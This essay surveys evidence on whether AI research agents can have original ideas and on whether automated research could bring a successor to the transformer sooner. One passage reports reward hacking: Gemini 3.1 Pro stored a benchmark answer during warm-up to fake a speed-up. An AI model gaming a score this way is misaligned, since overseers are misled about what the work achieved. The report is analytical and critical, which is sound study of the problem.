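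Not all of these failures come from a lack of ideas. An agent that forgets the page limit may just need a better memory, but one that can't think of a better experiment has a deeper problem. The study's many coauthors disagree about what that problem is. Some see too little creativity, while others see poor reasoning or a habit of settling on an early conclusion.

To test whether the software around the model had caused the problems, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own software for agents. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset that had changed over time, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But Sol's main experiments were again too small, and it made no novel contribution. This assessment is the team's own, as they report no marks from the original authors for Sol's paper.

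Some outside experts still think stricter software would solve part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story. Kirgis and colleagues have announced a larger follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. They could not include Fable 5 the first time because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

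### Hiding a method that people have found

Shadow evaluations need experts willing to spend days on a review. A less demanding approach is to withhold a successful human method and see whether agents can match its results. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) did this with five prominent conference papers from 2025. They gave an agent based on GPT-5 the data, tests and older methods from each paper, but not its new method. The agent improved on the older methods in only one of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human method.

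Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested agents on something closer to a new training regime. They compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper describing it, and their own methods had to be new only to them. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's gains, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

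An agent can raise its score on such tests with careful tuning, so the tests measure how useful an idea is rather than how new it is. They are also harder than they may appear. Many people try to improve training methods each year, and the testers choose one attempt that worked, which most other human projects would also fail to match.

In October 2026, *Into the Unknown* extended testing to the computational and physical sciences. Nine agents wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers, each in a direction chosen by an author of the original. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of research integrity, which includes whether the reported numbers match the recorded ones. A single failed criterion was enough to fail a check, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same submissions. Because people had supplied the direction and most follow-ups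 failed so early, the results are better evidence of careless execution than of a lack of ideas.

### Would people do any better?

To show that agents are less original than people, a study has to apply the same measure to both, because much human research would also count as recombination. In METR's classification of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest dominated by people, imported techniques contributed far more than invented ones.

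| Study | What counts as new | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, 2024 and 2025 | A reviewer's mark for novelty | Experts' ideas, marked in the same way |
| Li and colleagues | A core idea outside the task's standard methods | None for novelty |
| Zhang and colleagues | Distance from the nearest known solution | Best human scores, but no human novelty scores in the main results |
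| Tang and Yang | Distance from other ideas and from the starting papers | Human papers, measured in the same way |
| Tang and Yang | A question or method absent from the starting papers | None |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A mark for originality | The authors' own paper, which nobody marked |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues; Owen and Bye | A method that matches a withheld one | One successful human method per task |

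Li and colleagues had an expert's reference solution for every task but did not sort those solutions into the categories they used for the agents' solutions. Many of the tasks have well-known textbook solutions, so the experts may not have been much more original than the agents. In the shadow evaluations, the natural comparison would be a researcher with the same question and six days to answer it, but the authors had months and used far more computing power for their training runs.

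The two studies with a full human comparison had mixed results. Si and colleagues found that experts initially rated the model's ideas as more novel than people's. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers and covered a narrower range, though the difference in range was only 7.5%. Neither result suggests that agents are incapable of originality, but both give reasons to doubt that a large number of AI ideas will be very varied.

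*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) suggests that AI models are particularly weak at choosing research questions. It compared studies designed by AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. This fits Tang and Yang's finding that agents usually keep the questions in their starting papers.

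Letting agents work together more freely has not obviously changed this. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes an experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a chat workspace for twelve weeks, reviewed one another's studies and founded a journal. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Maier concludes that the experiment broadly supports a common view among researchers that agents are good at finding mistakes but poor at finding new insights. He qualifies both parts of this view, and the experiment had no comparable society of human researchers.

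Even if tests reliably showed that agents mostly recombine existing ideas, that would not rule out a paradigm change, because a paradigm change does not require a new idea. Translation systems already used attention before 2017, when the inventors of the transformer removed recurrence and built a model around attention. Under Li and colleagues' definition, one judge might have considered the transformer a structural insight and another a new arrangement of known parts.

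Tests of this size are also likely to miss rare successes. Suppose an agent had a useful and conceptually new idea once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a sample of 252 solutions contained no such idea would be 0.999²⁵², or about 78%. A company that made 100,000 attempts could expect about 100 such ideas, but it would have to recognise them among the other 99,900 attempts, which might be harder than producing them.

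The shadow evaluations are only limited evidence that AI reviewers could do this. The AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped with those of the human experts, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft. But both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as perceptive. The experiment therefore cannot show whether these reviewers would notice a good idea.

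### Problems with judges, tasks and models

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers by agents that had chosen their own questions. Both models gave high marks for correctness, averaging 4.4 and 3.8, and lower marks for novelty, 3.0 and 2.2. They agreed much less about individual papers. For one paper, the first model recommended minor revision, while the second recommended major revision or rejection.

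A lenient judge can also mislead the agent it reviews. Kirgis and colleagues' agents used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts that other reviewers had strongly criticised. Both agents gave the favourable review too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) likewise concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

Human experts have their own biases. In the shadow evaluations, the human authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That may be fair, but an agent with a different and better approach could have received the same criticism. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.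 They have published the reviews, so others can at least check the reasoning behind the marks.

A fixed score rewards a well-executed standard method as much as an original one, and sometimes rewards cheating more than either. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, models wrote down lessons from one task and used them on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lessons included a trick for faking work. On the next task, it stored the answer during warm-up and returned it when timing began, gaining 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 1 without speeding up the calculation. The team warns that training agents harder on such scores may produce more shortcuts rather than better research. Kirgis and colleagues, whose tasks had no such score, found no significant cheating of this kind.

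Most of these results come from models no longer at the frontier. *InnoGym* and *ResearchGym* mainly tested models from 2025, and Li and colleagues finished their runs in July 2026. Newer models have not yet produced a clearly different result on AI research itself. Fable 5 found no fundamentally new method in the NanoGPT speedrun in August, and Owen and Bye published their 15% figure in October. But AI systems have recently made mathematical discoveries, which is a reason not to treat these results as a lasting limit.

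## Evidence of originality from mathematics and research judgement

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled three well-known open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, so the models could not have copied them. These results are the best evidence so far that AI systems can do more than tune and recombine, although what was new is clearer in some than in others.

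### Three open problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1/5, every point away from the edge has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². That makes about 6*n* pairs. Better-chosen spacings give more, but the number of such neighbours per point still grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for every ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough.

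OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this conjecture. For some fixed ε > 0, the model constructed arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools already existed but apparently had not been used on this kind of problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto nevertheless called the result the first from autonomous AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

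The disproof would probably count as novel under the rules Li and colleagues used for engineering tasks, which allow a technique borrowed from an unrelated field, but it falls short of conceptual novelty in the stricter sense. Jacob Tsimerman, another Toronto mathematician, thinks AI's advantage is partly stamina, because it can keep working on difficult problems without being overwhelmed. The research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations showed little of this stamina.

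The second result concerns polynomial maps, which turn *n* numbers into *n* others by adding and multiplying. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has the inverse (x, y) → (x − y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map with a constant, non-zero determinant has a polynomial inverse, as the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*.

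On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found it with Claude Fable 5. Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the map, and a rough count shows why. A polynomial of degree five or less in three variables has up to 56 terms, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 168 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸, or about 10⁸⁰, maps to try.

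Something better than blind search must have guided the model, but the map came without an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that some simple properties account for which terms appear in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients. The counterexample is certainly a new mathematical object, but it is less clear whether a new idea lies behind it.

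The third result, from November, is a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. The conjecture concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits and are judged only by how many bits they read. A quantum computer can need exponentially fewer reads than a classical one on some specially structured inputs, but the theorem implies that it has no such advantage on most random inputs.

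In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson dates his work on the underlying question to around 1999. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019 but withdrew it after a colleague found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the new proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean has certified it, and Aaronson writes that human experts have gone through and understood it.

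Several experts who assessed the unit distance result thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually need new insights that also apply to other problems. By that reasoning, the Aaronson-Ambainis proof is the most likely of the three to yield new methods. But Lean's certificate only guarantees that the proof is correct, so specialists still have to judge how original its method is.

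AI has also made progress in mathematics by pushing a human method further. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how rich its rational solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding another record curve can't prove that there isn't one.

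### Research taste measured by results

Original ideas are of little use to a researcher who can't tell which ones are worth testing. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides research taste into strategic taste, choosing which goal to pursue, and tactical taste, choosing how to reach it. Most of the favourable evidence about AI concerns tactical taste.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models and 24 human experts on eight new research problems, including selecting pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. A sample problem, not used in the test, is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The person or model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so that coding skill matters less. Each attempt ends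 after 40 hours of computing on one H100 graphics chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first.

At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's score on a problem is then

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed / compute the model needed,

where both amounts are for reaching the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

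Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one problem, so the average covers the other seven. The average is geometric and multipliers often differed enormously between tasks, so this result does not mean that Opus 5.5 beat the best expert on every problem. For instance, multipliers of 20 and 0.2 would average √(20 × 0.2) = 2. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123 including salary.

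The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, relative to the expert's, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much faster at reaching good results, but their best results are not improving any faster than before.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and most of the better ones combined published methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of these, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% changed the structure of a borrowed component. The human sample is small, but it suggests that experts also mostly recombine existing methods on short problems with a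 clear score.

The best experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding whether a result was real. They first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Researchers at the frontier must also work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The experts also had the scoring rule when they worked, so the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage.

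### Judgement without a clear score

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers both kinds of work. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

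The trend appears more reliable than the horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a horizon. Real work is also harder than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's data as when OpenAI measured them on its internal work.

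METR also tried tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with researchers finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

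Models also do poorly at judging other people's plans. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed a strong preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance on the main test, though the margin of error for each model is about ten points.

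In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work fairly well, but matched its concrete approaches much less closely.

Both *TASTE* and *IdeaTaste* use human choices as the standard, which makes them poor tests of originality. A model with a better idea than anyone published in 2026 would lose marks for it. *TasteVal* avoids this by scoring the experiment's results, but it can do so only because it chose the problems in advance.

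### From proofs to new AI methods

Anyone who takes the mathematical results as a sign that AI will invent new AI paradigms needs four premises:

1. AI systems have had original ideas in mathematics.
2. The abilities behind those ideas carry over to AI research.
3. Testing an idea in AI research is cheap enough to try many and keep the good ones.
4. People have already posed the problems that matter, or AI systems can find them.

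The unit distance result supports the first premise, at least if using known tools in a new area counts as original. That kind of originality would be enough for a change of AI paradigm, since the transformer also put an existing technique to new use.

It is less certain that these abilities carry over to AI research. AI research involves a lot of mathematics and code, and long, patient reasoning should help in both fields. But Claude Fable 5, which produced the Jacobian counterexample in July, made only careful improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun in August. Unless there was no new method to find in that contest, this suggests success in mathematics is a weak guide to success in AI research.

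Ease of checking is probably the largest difference between the fields. Checking the Jacobian counterexample only requires multiplying out a determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that independent computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement. Long proofs used to be harder to check, as Keller and Klein's withdrawn proof shows, but a computer can now check a proof written in Lean. An AI system can therefore be useful in mathematics even if it produces thousands of bad ideas for every good one. A new training method can't be verified this way, because its benefit may depend on the settings or the random seed, and may disappear in a larger model.

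One reply is that small, cheap tests can rule out most bad ideas. Giving 1,000 ideas 40 chip-hours each would cost $100,000 at the $2.50 per chip-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use. Giving each of the ten best ideas 10,000 times as much computing would cost another $10 million, which a leading company could afford. This works well for ideas that show some benefit at a small scale, but not for designs that only do better than the alternatives in large models.

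Better judgement could also reduce the number of experiments needed, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the test. In *TasteVal*, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of this gap by about October 2030. Their forecast is for small experiments on familiar kinds of problems, and predictions may well be worse for an unfamiliar architecture.

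People posed the problems in these examples. Erdős and Aaronson had stated their conjectures precisely long before any AI system worked on them, and Alpöge credited a colleague, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian counterexample. Inventing a problem or a framework is a different achievement from solving a problem someone else has posed. Nobody can look up whether a new framework is right, and it may take years to find out whether it is useful.

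AI research may need less originality in choosing goals than mathematics does, because developers already know they want models that learn from less data or reach the same loss with less computing power. A system could find a new architecture while pursuing either goal. But someone still has to decide which of the many routes to such a goal deserves months of work, and neither the mathematical results nor *TasteVal* tests that decision. Jaffe and Sherburn entered their three-month trend into AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which raised the probability that improving research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating from 51% to 88%. To get the higher figure, they had to assume that models' skill at choosing problems will improve as fast as their skill at designing experiments.

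## Whether faster research brings a new paradigm sooner

A forecast of how fast AI will progress doesn't show whether that progress will include a new paradigm. A company might fit ten years' worth of algorithmic progress into one year by cleaning data, tuning settings and speeding up chip code, and still be using a transformer. Researchers could also find a successor to the transformer in a year of ordinary progress. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if automation speeds up algorithmic progress and some of the extra progress consists of paradigm changes.

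### Diminishing returns

Whether automated research keeps accelerating depends largely on how quickly good ideas run out. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard economic model of this problem to AI. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. For example, by 2026 better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, about 700-fold.

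The return to research, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems running on a fixed set of chips do all the research, and extra researchers don't get in one another's way. Doubling the systems' efficiency then doubles the amount of research they do, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

If r is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the next three take about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 months. An endless series of doublings would fit into 14 months, so progress would have to run into some other limit before then. If r is 0.5, the next three take 8, 16 and 32 months, and research slows down even though AI does all of it.

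The research organisation Forethought calls the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance it would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance it would fit in more than ten. A "year of progress" here includes the gains that normally come from extra chips, although only the software would be improving. Their model depends on r, the initial speed-up from full automation, the distance to the ultimate limits of software, and the degree to which extra researchers duplicate one another's work.

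Cunningham and colleagues tried to check whether AI progress would already keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 (the number e) adds roughly 6.5 points. With r at 1, progress would therefore keep accelerating only if each one-point gain, such as that from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, raised research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

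The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Anthropic's model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they also expect the value of each point to be rising, which an average over 16 points can hide. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth 19%, above the threshold.

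Progress can be fast without meeting this condition. AI help might double the speed of research, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, without that speed-up leading to further ones.

### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Automation mainly supplies more labour, so it matters how well labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common model,

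research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power and L is labour, weighted equally here. Suppose both start at 1 and labour grows 100-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and adding more labour would never more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek with data from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more of it per employee. This shift gives an estimated σ of about 2.6, which would make a software intelligence explosion at least possible.

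They then replaced computing power in the formula with the number of experiments a company could run at close to full size, because testing an idea for a larger model may require a larger experiment. The estimate for σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two figures may use different definitions. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be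 badly wrong.

If a company uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for its final training run, it could run nine full-size experiments per final run, or 9,000 at a thousandth of the size. More efficient algorithms would not raise either number if the company used the savings to make its final run more powerful. Progress therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

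A σ of zero is hard to believe, because better judgement can replace some experiments, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal*. But the problems in *TasteVal* were small enough to fit on one chip, and the companies' large experiments may be much harder to replace.

Current agents also seem to run out of useful ideas before they run out of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which an agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. Human labour costs more at first, roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns diminish much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run.

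As long as people must do part of the research, their time can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves computing limits aside and treats research tasks as complements, so doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more research and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If choosing a new direction is one of the last tasks to be automated, automation may for some time produce far more tuning but only slightly more exploration.

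### How much past progress came from large changes

Past progress in language models seems to have come mostly from one large change. If it had come almost entirely from small improvements, there would be little reason to expect faster research to bring new paradigms. Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers as part of an attempt to account for all the gains in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At 2023 training budgets, the changes they could account for together improved efficiency about 3,360-fold.

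| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each share is the logarithm of one gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is log 352 / log 3,360, or about 0.72. The transformer is the only paradigm change in the table, since Chinchilla scaling is a kind of tuning.

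These figures are extrapolations from very small models, and they mostly leave out improvements in training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Even if better data and other small improvements produced all of that factor, the transformer would still account for about 59% of the gain on a log scale (log 352 / log 22,000).

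Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in bursts, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures. This makes it harder to forecast very fast progress while assuming that the architecture will stay the same. If small improvements together yield less than a tenfold gain, a company can't get a decade of progress from them in a year. However, the study stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reasoning models, which by one estimate were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

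The same results suggest that extra labour can speed up only part of what people call algorithmic progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from at most about 77-fold in 2017 to 352-fold by 2023 because companies trained larger models, which required more chips rather than a new idea. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture-of-experts layers gains about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against the LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. Multiplying the 63% rate to estimate the effect of automated research would therefore credit automated researchers with gains that come from more computing power.

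Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how this could limit automated research. Suppose capability is

C = min(A, T) · T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Doubling T as well would raise C to 400.

They also offer a more optimistic explanation of the same history. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because constant scaling gave them reason to look for such algorithms. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups do today. Chip shortages might then have more effect on which new designs they find than on whether they find any.

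### A worked illustration

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. It is an illustration rather than a forecast. Between 2012 and 2024, leading language models went through two changes that clearly pass the technical test, the move to transformers and the move to reasoning models. That is one every six years. Suppose that such changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, one every T years at human pace, and that automation makes research m times as fast. The chance of at least one change within h years is then

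1 − exp(−mh/T).

With T = 6 and h = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Speed-up m | Chance within half a year | Chance if large runs take as long as before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 4 | 28% | 16% |
| 10 | 57% | 20% |
| 50 | 98% | 23% |

At a speed-up of 10, half a year yields as much research as five years at human pace. *AI 2027* gives its later models speed-ups of 4, 10 and 50.

The last column assumes that a share s = 0.3 of unaided research time goes to large training runs, which extra labour can't shorten. Automation speeds up only the remaining 70%, so the overall speed-up is 1/(s + (1 − s)/m), or about 3.2 for m = 50. Even with infinitely fast researchers, the speed-up would be only 3.3, which gives a 24% chance. *AI 2027*'s multipliers are supposed to allow for the time experiments take, so the column shows what would happen if they didn't account for the large runs.

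All three inputs are guesses. Two past events are too few to estimate T well, and a standard 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 1.7 to 50 years. With a speed-up of 10, the chance of a change within half a year would be about 95% if the average gap is 1.7 years and 10% if it is 50. The value of s is no more certain, and it could change. Companies might learn to do without some of the large runs, or automated researchers might make each new model so quickly that waiting for training takes up most of the time.

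The formula also assumes that automation speeds up the search for new paradigms as much as it speeds up other research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a trained model run faster, and to help less with architectures, where checking takes more. If agents made tuning ten times as fast but the search for new designs only 1.5 times as fast, the chance of a new paradigm within half a year would be 12%, compared with 57% if the search were also ten times as fast.

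Assuming a constant rate also leaves out other factors. The next paradigm may be harder to find than the last one, or easier because researchers are close to the limits of the present design. The rate may depend on the supply of chips as much as on labour. It is also unclear whether a paradigm arrives when it is discovered or when a leading company adopts it. Researchers had published looped transformers years before OpenAI reportedly used one in Astra, so a model of discovery can be quite wrong about the timing of adoption.

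### Why the transformer might last

Chips and software favour the designs that companies already use. Sakana AI gives the example of sparse networks, which save energy by activating only the neurons they need for a given input. Current chips are made for dense computation, which uses every neuron, so Sakana AI and the chipmaker Nvidia had to develop a new data format and new low-level code before sparse language models ran faster. Without such work, a new architecture can run more slowly than the transformer even if it needs fewer calculations. ASI-Arch's best designs had this problem and trained more slowly than DeltaNet.

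Automation could weaken this kind of lock-in. Writing fast chip code is laborious and easy to score, so it suits agents well, and AlphaEvolve has already improved such code for the transformer. Agents can't quickly redesign the chips already in data centres, but they might make it much easier to test an unusual AI design fairly on them.

The success of the current paradigm also discourages people from looking for a new one. According to Sakana AI, the main components of current systems work so well that researchers can keep making progress by adjusting them, and many have an incentive to do so. Research agents learned from a literature mostly about the current paradigm, and the ideas they propose tend to stay close to the papers they start from.

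Many gains are probably still available without a new paradigm. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and they think developers are only beginning to learn how to build good reinforcement learning environments. AI systems could help design those environments. Each gain also raises the standard a new paradigm has to meet. If transformers become three times as efficient each year, a new design that takes a year to develop must make up a factor of three. If research were four times as fast, the factor would be 3⁴, or 81. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because automation would also speed up work on the new design, and many improvements in data would benefit both it and transformers.

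Small tests can also miss designs that outperform others only at large scale, so finding one may take someone willing to risk a lot of computing power on a design that looked unpromising in small tests.

### Why it might not

Cheap AI labour could change which ideas are seriously tried. Sakana AI complains that researchers worry about rival groups publishing first and feel pressure to raise benchmark scores. An AI agent has no career to protect, so a company could assign a thousand agents to ideas that few people would risk several years on. Someone would still have to keep paying for the agents' chips through a long run of poor results. In the Dublin experiment, the agent went back to safe proposals after a bold one failed, so removing career incentives may not be enough to keep agents working on risky ideas.

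Fast progress on the easy parts of a system also makes the remaining parts more important. Cunningham and colleagues give a model in which a system has two necessary processes whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

A is overall efficiency, A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are both 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process 100 times as efficient raises A only to 0.99, less than double. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. Once it ends, the only large gains left are in the part that automation hasn't improved. If that part is the architecture, a company would have a much stronger reason to work on it than it does today.

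They also consider it plausible that research agents will be good at raising benchmark scores but worse at making major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new environments. Even so, a narrow system could find such a breakthrough while trying to raise a score. Their example is an algorithm that learns from very little data and updates the model's weights while people are using it, which would be a paradigm change.

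### People looking for a successor

A new paradigm may come from people before automated research gets very far. In September 2026 Sakana AI announced a group to look for alternatives to scaling the transformer. The company's chief technology officer, Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer, argues that the transformer's success has stifled the research freedom that made it possible.

The group's projects go well beyond tuning. One, called Continuous Thought Machines, gives artificial neurons some of the structure of biological ones and represents information in how groups of neurons synchronise. Another replaces backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error, with predictive coding, an older idea from neuroscience. Predictive coding adjusts each part of the network using local information, instead of sending error signals back through the whole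 network as backpropagation does. It used to work poorly in deep networks, but Sakana AI reports that its version can train networks with up to 1,000 layers. Neither project has yet produced a rival to the leading language models.

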